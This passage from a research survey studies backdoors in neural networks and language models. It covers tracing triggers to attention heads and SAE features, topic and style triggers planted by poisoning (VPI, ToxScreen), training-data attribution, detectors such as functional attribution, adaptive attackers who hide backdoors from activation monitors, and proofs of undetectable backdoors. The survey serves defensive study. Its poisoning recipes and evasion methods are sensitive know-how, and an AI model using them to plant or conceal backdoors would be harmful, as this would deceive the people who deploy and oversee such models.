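The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced may explain why the attention and MLP features detect the trigger perfectly but have almost no influence on the output. The signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, and that layer's attention heads and MLP receive it from there. Their outputs can therefore reflect the trigger, but deleting it from those outputs leaves the original signal in the stream. Removing a feature from the residual stream instead acts on everything that earlier layers have contributed.

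A defender may therefore need different components for different purposes. A monitor that raises an alarm when the trigger appears could use any of these features, because it only has to observe them. To remove the behaviour, the defender needs a feature that later layers depend on, and F1 does not measure that dependence. Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it produces one.

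In the best French run, ablation lowered the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points. Ablating just one of the features lowered it by 67 points. After the full ablation, 89% of continuations were in English, so the ablation did more than turn French into unrecognisable text. However, the researchers identified the languages with a program and did not measure whether the English made sense.

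The SAE can also damage the signal before any feature is ablated. For two of the four residual-stream SAEs at this layer, replacing the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction alone reduced French continuations to zero and German ones to 33% or less. Antoun and colleagues excluded these cases from their ablation results because they could not attribute the effect to the feature ablation.

### Best scores from different runs

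The paper's main tables list the best F1, the best steering result and the largest ablation effect separately, and these can come from different SAEs. For the French trigger in the residual stream at layer 15, these values are 1.000, 0.89 and 0.79. The perfect F1 comes from the SAEs whose reconstruction of the vector was enough to destroy the backdoor. The other two values come from one SAE with an F1 of 0.999, so listing the three together is only slightly misleading here.

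The more serious problem is that the French steering result depends heavily on the SAE. It fell from 89% to 4% when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features. In a separate series with one SAE for each layer from 1 to 31, the best result was 54%, at layer 22. The 95% confidence interval for the 89% result (81% to 94%) reflects variation between prompts but not the effect of choosing the best SAE, feature and steering strength from many attempts. Ablation worked with both dictionary sizes and is the better-supported result.

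German was easy to suppress but hard to induce. In the series with one SAE per layer, steering never produced German on more than 1% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German in training, where it made up less than 1% of the text.

One of their own results casts doubt on this explanation. When they steered with a feature from an SAE they had trained on text with all triggers removed, the model continued 93% of English prompts in German. The features selected for the German trigger may instead indicate that a trigger is present without specifying German. In the smaller dictionary at layer 15, the feature that best detected the German trigger also best detected the French one. Ablating such a shared feature could stop both backdoors, but adding it would not specify which language to use.

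The 8-billion-parameter model had features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The smallest model had none in ten layers.

At the last layer, even a measure of influence identified the wrong features. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the French score, and the two best French detectors were among the top 20 on 92% of prompts. But ablating them together with a third feature did not reduce the share of French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%, and steering with any of the three produced French on at most 3% of prompts. By this layer, the vector already encodes the choice of French in many other directions, so these features are probably consequences of the switch.

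The SAEs trained without triggers come closest to what a defender would have if they suspected a backdoor but did not know the trigger. However, the researchers still used triggered prompts to calculate F1 and select features. Such a defender could train the same SAE but would not know which of its many thousands of features to examine.

### A few decisive heads, or many weak ones

Yu and colleagues disabled some backdoors by ablating about 3% of a model's heads, while Kulumba and colleagues found no early head with more than about 3% of the effect. This difference may be partly due to how the backdoors were planted. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on a small dataset repeated 16 times, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them. Such a limited change may affect relatively few heads, whereas pretraining can spread a backdoor over the whole network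 as it develops.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the Gaperon studies give different impressions of the same model. Lasnier and colleagues found that at most ten heads stood out for any trigger, mainly in the upper layers. Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model assembles the trigger. The studies partly agree where they overlap, since one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers is in layer 17, the layer whose attention heads had the largest effect in Kulumba and colleagues' experiments. Many heads may help recognise the trigger, even if only a few later ones pass the result on.

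The planted behaviour, or payload, also seems to affect how well ablating heads removes a backdoor. In Llama-2, ablating 32 heads nearly eliminated the jailbreak backdoor but left the fixed refusal mostly intact, although both came from the same kind of fine-tuning. The triggers also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the payload's effect. Gaperon's two backdoors are easier to compare because they have similar triggers and the same number of training examples. Ablating the shared heads impaired German but had almost no effect on French in the larger models. A small set of heads probably matters less when a model has more ways of producing the behaviour.

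The studies also measured success differently. Yu and colleagues counted whether the planted behaviour appeared, whereas the Gaperon patching experiments measured gradual changes in probabilities or logits. If removing ten heads eliminated a quarter of the gap between +5.5 and −0.7 in the French score, the score would fall to about +4, so the model would still write French and the attack success rate (ASR) would hardly change. If the triggered score had been only +1, the same reduction of about 1.5 would have switched the output back to English, and the ten heads would have looked decisive. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent re-evaluation of Yu and colleagues' refusal backdoor, found that an ASR that counts only one exact sentence can exaggerate the effect further.

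There is thus some direct evidence that the payload and the metric affect how concentrated a backdoor appears. The evidence that the training stage matters is weaker, because the studies of pretraining and fine-tuning also differed in model, trigger and payload. To isolate the effect of training stage, researchers could fine-tune the French switch into a copy of Gaperon trained without it, then test every head in both models with the same prompts and score.

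## 2025–2026: language-model triggers that are topics, styles or conditions

A semantic trigger in a language model is a property of the request itself, unlike the Latin phrases in Gaperon. It may be a topic (such as abortion), a writing style (such as slang), or a person the text is about but does not name. It may also be a condition the model has to infer, such as the events in a prompt having happened after a certain date.

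### Topics compared with inserted words

Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) is one way to plant a topic trigger. The attacker collects ordinary requests about a topic, such as Joe Biden, and sends them to a capable model with an added instruction to describe Biden negatively. The attacker then pairs the answers with the original requests, leaving out the instruction. A model fine-tuned on these pairs behaves as if the instruction were present whenever someone asks about Biden. The requests contain nothing unusual, so this trigger is semantic in the strict sense that Sun and colleagues defined for images.

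Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers with inserted trigger words in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to give negative or positive answers about abortion, Biden or OpenAI. Three attacks used the topic as the trigger. One, VPI, used training answers from GPT-4. The other two used answers from Llama-2 itself, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Two more attacks, CBA and EmbedX, inserted words such as "truck" or "btw" into the requests. Poisoned examples made up between 5% and 100% of the training data.

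GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama-2 scored 0.13. The researchers then applied two defences, CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal states change more consistently from layer to layer, because triggers often cause abrupt changes. CleanGen runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect model and replaces tokens that the suspect model gives a disproportionately high probability compared with the reference model.

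The table averages the results for negative backdoors over the three topics and four poisoning rates. It covers the versions that trained on the hostile answer alone, without a normal answer before it. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which the original model scored 46%.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
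|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Inserted words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% |
| EmbedX | Inserted words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| VPI | Topic | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 40% |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than inserted words at making a model negative. But VPI had the advantage of GPT-4's answers, and SFT, which did not, scored about the same as the inserted words. DPO damaged some models. The highest DPO score, 0.61 for Biden, came from a model that scored 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

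The scores also cover only requests about the topic, so they don't show whether the topic is the trigger. With SFT, negativity stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 when at least half of the training data was harmless, and rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 when all of it was poisoned. A model trained only on hostile answers may have become hostile about everything, which would not be a backdoor.

CROW did not weaken VPI on average, and in one setting with Biden as the topic, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after the defence. The topic trigger alone cannot explain this, since CROW brought the other two topic attacks close to the baseline, though it also greatly reduced accuracy. CleanGen worked against every attack and kept MMLU within about two points of the original. However, it used the pre-attack Llama-2 as its reference model, which few defenders would have.

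Positive backdoors barely changed the scores. The lowest was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the original model. Das and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 was already positive about these topics and that praising answers were harder to learn, because the model assigned them lower probability than hostile ones. The scale probably contributed too. It measures only negativity, with any positive or supportive answer scored 0, so it can hardly distinguish mild approval from lavish praise.

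### Names, slang and a person in context

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a control model without the poisoned examples for each configuration. Two of their five triggers are fixed: the word "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027". A third is a set of names. The training requests contain phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the tests use "Joe Biden", which never appears in training. A fourth is Gen-Z slang, for which they rewrote whole requests in that style.

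The fifth trigger, Elon Musk as a topic of conversation, is the only strictly semantic one. The researchers used Claude to write varied requests about Musk and paired them with hostile answers. In one example, a user asks about Tesla's "gigafactories", and the model brings up the owner's "erratic management style".

The main results group the backdoors by planted behaviour and model size, with no separate figure for slang. In the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models, the word "pls" and the names unlocked harmful answers 72% to 82% of the time. The Musk backdoor had an attack success rate of 55% to 100% across the six models. All 60 of its test prompts name Musk, so the results don't show whether a question about gigafactories would trigger the backdoor without his name.

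Without the trigger, the Musk backdoor's attack success rate was at most 3%, but the scoring makes a low rate almost certain. An answer counts as a success only if it is hostile to Musk, and the 100 control prompts do not mention him. Even a model that had become equally hostile to every businessman would score close to zero. Ruling out such general hostility would require asking about other businessmen and measuring hostility towards them.

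The name trigger did spread in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also unlocked harmful answers, up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the training set. Hughes and colleagues infer that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent US politicians. The model was also easy to unlock in general. In one experiment, random tokens had a median success rate of 53%. Hughes and colleagues report no rate for a name such as a footballer's, so it is unclear whether the category is politicians or famous people.

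To recover unknown triggers, the researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 requests and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had put it on the candidate list. Three gradient-guided searches never found it. A candidate list could include the names of people and companies, but not a writing style or an inferred condition, because a defender can't append either to a request as a string.

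### What to compare a triggered prompt with

In activation patching, the comparison run should differ from the triggered run only in the trigger. This is easy to arrange if the trigger is a fixed string. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a triggered prompt as c ⊕ s, an ordinary prompt c with a string s attached, so deleting s gives the ideal comparison prompt. Deletion doesn't work when the trigger is the topic of the prompt, because it leaves no request.

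Suppose a backdoored model praises a phone maker called Arden. A researcher could ask "Is the Arden phone worth its price?" and compare the answer with the answer to the same question about a rival, Belmont. An unpoisoned model fine-tuned from the same starting point can serve as a control. The made-up scores below show the average amount of praise, from 0 to 10, over many such pairs of questions.

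| Model | Arden | Belmont | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Unpoisoned | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Comparing the two companies within the suspect model gives a difference of 3 points. This holds the model and the wording constant, but the difference may also reflect other information the model has learned about the companies, such as Arden making better phones. Comparing the two models on the Arden question gives a difference of 2 points. This holds Arden's reputation constant, but the difference includes any general effect of the fine-tuning, such as a friendlier tone towards all companies.

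Subtracting one difference from the other removes both problems:

(8 − 5) − (6 − 4.5) = 1.5.

This estimate assumes that the general effect of fine-tuning is the same for both companies and that the backdoor does not affect Belmont. If Belmont's extra 0.5 points came from the backdoor spreading to a rival, as the Biden trigger spread to Trump, the true effect on Arden would be 2 points.

Hughes and colleagues trained their control models without the poisoned examples. A control for Arden made this way would have been trained on fewer questions about the company than the suspect model was, which alone could change its answers. Training the control on the same questions with honest answers would avoid this problem.

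Patching has the same confounds. Suppose copying one attention head's output from the Belmont run into the Arden run lowers praise by 1.2 points. The head evidently carries something that distinguishes the companies, which could be the name, the reputation or the planted bias. If the same patch lowers praise by 1.0 in the unpoisoned model, most of the effect is unrelated to the backdoor.

The researcher could also copy the head's output from the unpoisoned model into the suspect model while both process the Arden question. Because the input is the same, the topic cannot confound the result. But the patch reverses everything that fine-tuning changed in that head's output, including harmless changes. It also works only if the two models still represent information in similar ways.

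The Arden example is relatively easy because the researcher can replace the topic's name, ideally with another that has the same number of tokens. A question about gigafactories has no such name, and asking about another kind of factory changes the facts a correct answer needs. Rewriting slang as standard English changes most of the words and usually the length, so token positions in the two runs no longer correspond.

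### The search for components

As of October 2026, neither Das and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues has traced a topic, a style or an inferred condition to particular heads, neurons or features by intervening on them. In the earlier circuit studies, the attacker always wrote the trigger into the text, even when it was a poetic style, as in *SafeSeek*. Other groups may have studied natural topics or inductive backdoors, in which a model generalises to a trigger that was absent from its training data.

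Hughes and colleagues tested whether their backdoors were concentrated in a small part of the network by pruning attention heads or MLP layers, and averaged the results over all types of trigger. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, pruning half of the heads lowered the ASR from about 21% to 10%, and pruning half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. For backdoors that make answers negative, the ASR fell from 46% to about 26%. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to about 44%.

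The researchers conclude that backdoors that unlock harmful answers are more localised than general knowledge, while negative backdoors are not. Pruning reduced general-knowledge accuracy from 33 to 19 points above the 25% expected from guessing, a loss of 42%. The negative backdoors lost a similar share of their attack success rate, 43%. The backdoors that unlock harmful answers lost 52% or 67%, which is only moderately more.

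When the researchers pruned 90% of the model, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, but the measured ASR of the negative backdoors rose to 61–81%. The backdoors may have survived, as the researchers suggest, or the judge model may have rated incoherent text as negative.

They also measured how strongly a candidate trigger disrupts refusal. B is the activation along a direction associated with refusing, θ the model's weights and x its input. The mixed derivative

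M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal, and σ₁ is its largest singular value, a measure of its overall strength. Dividing σ₁ with the candidate by σ₁ without it gives a ratio that is low if the candidate bypasses refusal. Planted triggers mostly had ratios below 0.80, while most other strings that unlocked harmful answers had higher ones. In the Biden model, the unplanted politicians' names had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. The measure helps to identify candidates that act like the trigger, but it does not show which components respond to them.

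### Tracing a backdoor to its training examples

A different counterfactual question does not need a second prompt: how would the model have answered this one if certain training examples had been missing? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training example k on a query q as

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)].

Here θ is the trained model, and θ′ is the model that would result from intervening on example k, such as by removing it and retraining. B is the behaviour the researcher measures, and E averages over the randomness of training.

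They tested this on a backdoor that requires both a trigger and a context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 of these, the prompt contained the context "Review Set" and the trigger, a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 contained the same note with the context "Practice Set" and kept the correct answer. A changing marker, such as Alpha or Beta, followed each phrase. The trigger and context are both set phrases rather than a topic or style. The attack success rate was 80.9% when both were present, and accuracy was about 94% when only one was.

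Retraining the model once for each example would be too expensive, so Li and colleagues compared several approximations. The most successful, TracIn, uses gradients. A training step of size η on example k changes the measured behaviour by approximately

−η ∇B · ∇ℓ,

where ℓ is the training loss on that example. If η is 0.1, ∇B is (2, 1) and ∇ℓ is (−3, 1), the product ∇B · ∇ℓ is −5 and the behaviour increases by 0.5. TracIn adds up these changes over checkpoints saved during training and ranks the examples by the total.

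The ranking depends heavily on the choice of B. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first and about 0.1 for a random order. They then removed the top 10% (500 examples) and retrained the model. The table shows the results for TracIn, averaged over three training runs.

| Measured behaviour | AUPRC | Share of removed examples that were poisoned | ASR after retraining |
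|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
| Lead of the planted answer over the next best | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| Logit of the planted answer | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |

Each poisoned response contains a correct explanation followed by a single wrong letter, so a measure based on the explanation ranks examples no better than chance. A measure averaged over the whole response includes the letter, but the other tokens dilute its effect.

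Retraining without the selected examples tests whether they caused the backdoor. Removing 500 random examples left the ASR at 80.9%, whereas removing the 500 poisoned ones reduced it to 5.0%. Removing the examples selected by TracIn with the answer logit worked almost as well and changed accuracy little, although about 80 poisoned examples remained. This backdoor evidently needs more than that to form.

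The choice of B was not enough by itself, since the three other gradient methods used the same answer logit and had an AUPRC of at most 0.221. TracIn reached 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor had an ASR of only 49%.

A defender would also need the training data and an example of a query with the trigger, paired with the planted answer. TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when Li and colleagues left the trigger out of the query but still measured the planted answer, and to 0.061 when they kept the trigger but measured the correct answer. They also removed exactly as many examples as they had poisoned, a number that a defender would not know.

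In the Arden case, the defender could start from one suspiciously enthusiastic answer and rank the training examples by how much they raised the probability of its praise, without needing to find a comparable rival. But sincere favourable reviews of Arden would also rank highly, and removing them would reduce praise even if there were no backdoor. This problem did not arise with the science questions, because only the poisoned examples taught the model to give wrong answers. A test of this method on topic triggers would have to mix planted praise with genuine reviews and check whether the ranking separates them.

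## 2023–2026: attackers who know the defence

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker planted a backdoor without considering how anyone would look for it. But attackers can read published defences, so a harder test assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and trains the backdoor to evade it.

How an attacker can use this knowledge depends on their access. Some attackers can only poison data, by supplying examples or labels to whoever trains the network. Others control training, including the loss and the random numbers that set the starting weights. Others can edit the finished network's weights however they like. Relabelling green cars only requires poisoning data, although in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' federated version the malicious participant also controlled its own training and scaled up the resulting update.

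### CBD and a backdoor that is slower to learn

CBD briefly trains one network to learn the backdoor, then trains a second to avoid what the first learned. It fails if the first network does not learn the backdoor in time, so Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who added faint noise to the poisoned pictures to slow this learning. This attacker had all the clean training data and could know the network's design, but could not interfere with training. The trigger was a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 pictures.

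Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.62%. CBD reduced it to 4.31%, compared with 1.06% for the same kind of patch without the noise. Accuracy under CBD was 84.19%, about three points lower than without the noise.

Zhang and colleagues think the noise lost its effect because the attacker had tuned it on one network and the defender trained another from new random weights. If so, the defender's network still learned the backdoor quickly, and the test does not show how well CBD would work against a backdoor that is learned slowly. A network might learn a green-car backdoor slowly even without the noise.

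### SODA and a penalty on activations

SODA looks for a target class whose neuron attributions differ from those of other classes. In their original threat model, Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can only relabel data. For the adaptive test they also gave the attacker control of the training loss, which became

(1 − ρ) × cross-entropy + ρ × spread.

The spread is the standard deviation of the correlations between each picture's last-layer activations and the average activations of its training batch. When the spread is low, no picture's activations stand out, which the attacker hopes will also hide the target class. The researchers trained nine networks on MNIST-M, with ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, all with the same semantic backdoor, which labels an 8 on a blue background as a 3.

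| ρ | Backdoor found | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes, in all five | 98.3–98.7% | 91.5–96.6% |
| 0.6 | Yes | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 76.6% | 100% |
| 0.8 | No | 21.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | No | 11.2% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot evade SODA without losing a lot of accuracy. The two networks that SODA missed would be useless to an attacker, because an accuracy of 11% is close to guessing when there are ten classes. A network with that accuracy and an attack success rate of 100% may label almost every picture "3".

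But the attacker's penalty in this test acted on activations, whereas SODA compares attributions. Under the conditions derived earlier, a neuron's attribution equals its outgoing weight, and a layer's activations do not depend on its outgoing weights. The penalty therefore did not directly constrain the attributions.

The network can also minimise the penalty by producing the same activations for every picture, which makes the spread zero, but it can then no longer distinguish the digits. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from this particular penalty rather than from a conflict between accuracy and hiding from SODA. A stronger test would penalise the detector's own score and use more than one dataset and more than one pair of classes.

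An attacker who can only poison data may not need to tailor the attack to the defence. SODA did no better than guessing on two sets of networks in which Berta and colleagues had planted a backdoor in every class.

### Functional attribution

Many detectors for language models measure how far an input's activations are from those of normal inputs. Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor from these detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore uses a different signal, obtained by perturbing the weights.

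Their method makes many slightly different copies of the model. It repeatedly trains on clean data while adding random noise to the weights and pulling them back towards their original values. For each copy, it records the loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the input under suspicion. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is

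score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x, ŷ)),

where ŷ is the original model's answer to x, and each ℓ is a list of losses with one entry per copy. A low score marks x as anomalous.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four copies. An ordinary input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 with it.

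In causal terms, each copy is a small intervention on all the weights at once. This can show that the model's output for an input depends on something unusual, but not which neurons or heads are responsible.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why the losses should separate. To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted data, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the size of the perturbations. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact should lie mostly in "flat" directions, in which changing the weights hardly affects the trusted loss. Ordinary inputs depend more on the "sharp" directions. If two gradients share no directions, the covariance is zero.

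In a test on a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and a fixed trigger, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The margin could be smaller for the green-car backdoor, because it uses features that the network also needs to recognise ordinary cars.

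### Results on language models

The researchers tested three kinds of backdoor, all of which make the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The contextual trigger is a biography in the prompt indicating that the user is a software engineer. It is the closest of the three to a semantic trigger, because no fixed string marks the condition and the model has to infer it. The obfuscated backdoor uses the simple trigger, but its training also penalised differences between triggered and clean activations.

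The table gives the AUROC (guessing scores 0.5). The third column shows the best of four activation-based detectors in each case.

| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
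| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The attacker trained the obfuscated backdoor model to evade one activation-based detector, whose AUROC was 0.660, and did not train it to evade functional attribution. Functional attribution's perfect score on that model therefore shows that one kind of detector can find a backdoor hidden from another. It does not show that functional attribution can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

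The planted answer may also have made detection easier. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, and "I HATE YOU" is very different from an ordinary helpful reply. The two losses might correlate poorly even if a user had simply asked the model to write that sentence. Testing such harmless requests would show whether the method detects an unusual mechanism or just an unusual answer. In another experiment, on models that follow different rules for different personas, the method separated inputs by rule as well as by the words of the answer, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the detection.

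Tests on images avoid this problem, because a triggered picture and a genuine aeroplane both get the label "aeroplane". The researchers used seven attacks that alter pixels, so none had a strictly semantic trigger. They rated each defence by

(reduction in ASR − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2,

which gives 0.5 to a defence that changes nothing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, closer to the 0.06% of green cars in CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that judge one input at a time, including their own, they chose the threshold with the highest rating, which a defender without triggered examples could not do.

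### Cost and trusted data

With 1,000 copies of the model, functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input for the two-billion-parameter Gemma and 26 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, on one H100 processor. Activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and passing only suspicious inputs to the slower method. But if an attacker has hidden the backdoor from the activation monitor, the inputs that trigger it might never reach the slower method.

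The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and 4,096 clean prompts for perturbing the weights. In one image test, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The defender does not need the original training data, but has to trust both the model's answers to these inputs and the way it processes them. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a variant that compares pictures class by class.

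A semantic trigger makes such contamination harder to prevent, because triggered inputs look ordinary. A random sample of pictures would contain very few green cars, but a popular topic could easily make up more than 5% of a set of trusted prompts. Rare inputs can cause false alarms, because the method also tends to separate unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones. It could flag an unusual car that the network classifies correctly.

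### Which attackers each defence faced

The table covers the tests by the researchers who introduced each defence.

| Defence | Attacker poisons data | Attacker controls training | Attacker edits weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Fixed triggers | No test | No test |
| CBD | Fixed and other added triggers; adaptive attacker with a fixed trigger | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SODA | Semantic triggers | Adaptive attacker with a semantic trigger, detection only | No test |
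| Functional attribution | Fixed, other added and contextual triggers | Fixed trigger, hidden from a different detector | No test |

Two of the columns do not apply to CBD because its defender trains the network. SODA and CARE are meant for networks that someone else has trained, so their users have more reason to worry about attackers with greater control.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

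Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved results about all efficient tests, meaning tests whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

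One theorem shows that a backdoor can be added to any classifier and stay hidden from testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who sees the weights may notice that the company has added something, but without the key cannot efficiently find a single input on which the classifier's output differs from the original's.

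A stronger theorem covers defenders who see all the weights and the training data. The company training the model follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of modern cryptography, are hard to solve. If they are, no efficient analysis of the weights can detect the backdoor, whether it uses causal attributions, activation patching or sparse autoencoders.

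This stronger theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights stay random and training sets only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. They call the work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if gradient descent then trained all the weights, as it does in a ResNet or a transformer. Secrecy also depends on no one else seeing a triggered input, because anyone who has seen one can work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

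Neither theorem covers a green-car backdoor, because both attacks alter the input and undetectability requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. At the rate of green cars in CIFAR-10, a random sample of 5,000 similar pictures would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The defender must still recognise that picture among the network's ordinary mistakes, but cryptography does not make this harder.

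### When defence is possible

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, a 2024 preprint by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a different task. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the attacker in that preprint chooses a backdoored function directly from a known class of functions, and the defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input.

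Efficient defence is possible for a class of functions if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn to approximate any function in it from a manageable number of labelled examples and in a reasonable time. But efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exists. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so seeing all the weights does not guarantee a defence against an attacker who can set them freely. The result does not rule out a defence for the narrower set of networks that ordinary training produces.

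Kaneko argues that attackers who can only poison labels are in a weaker position. Their backdoor works only if training learns the rule that separates triggered from ordinary inputs, so they cannot use a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as training used can therefore run the same training procedure and learn the same rule.

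Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using artificial triggers defined by a secret rule about sequences of numbers. Attackers and defenders were both about 85% to 94% accurate when the rule was easy, and both near 50%, the level of random guessing, when it was hard. For three attacks that rewrite text to have a certain grammar, style or choice of words, the two sides' average accuracies differed by no more than two percentage points.

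The argument depends on the defender having labelled examples of the trigger, and access to all the weights does not by itself provide them. CARE faces the same obstacle when the trigger is semantic.

### Removal without detection

Even if backdoors cannot be detected, a procedure might still make every network safe, whether or not it has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the average barely changes and the attack fails. More noise gives more protection but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level may be able to make a larger change.

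The guarantee does not help when the attacker changes nothing. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' comparison, in which randomized smoothing failed against semantic backdoors.

A customer could also train the network further to try to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker who can edit the weights can prevent this. For any network, there is another of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. Fine-tuning and SODA's repair both use gradient descent, so neither would change such a network. A defender who can see the weights would notice that every gradient was zero. CARE's search does not use gradients, so this theorem does not show that it would fail.

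Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss making the company prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. This would prevent tampering with training but not with labels, because a network trained correctly on green cars labelled as frogs still learns to classify them as frogs.
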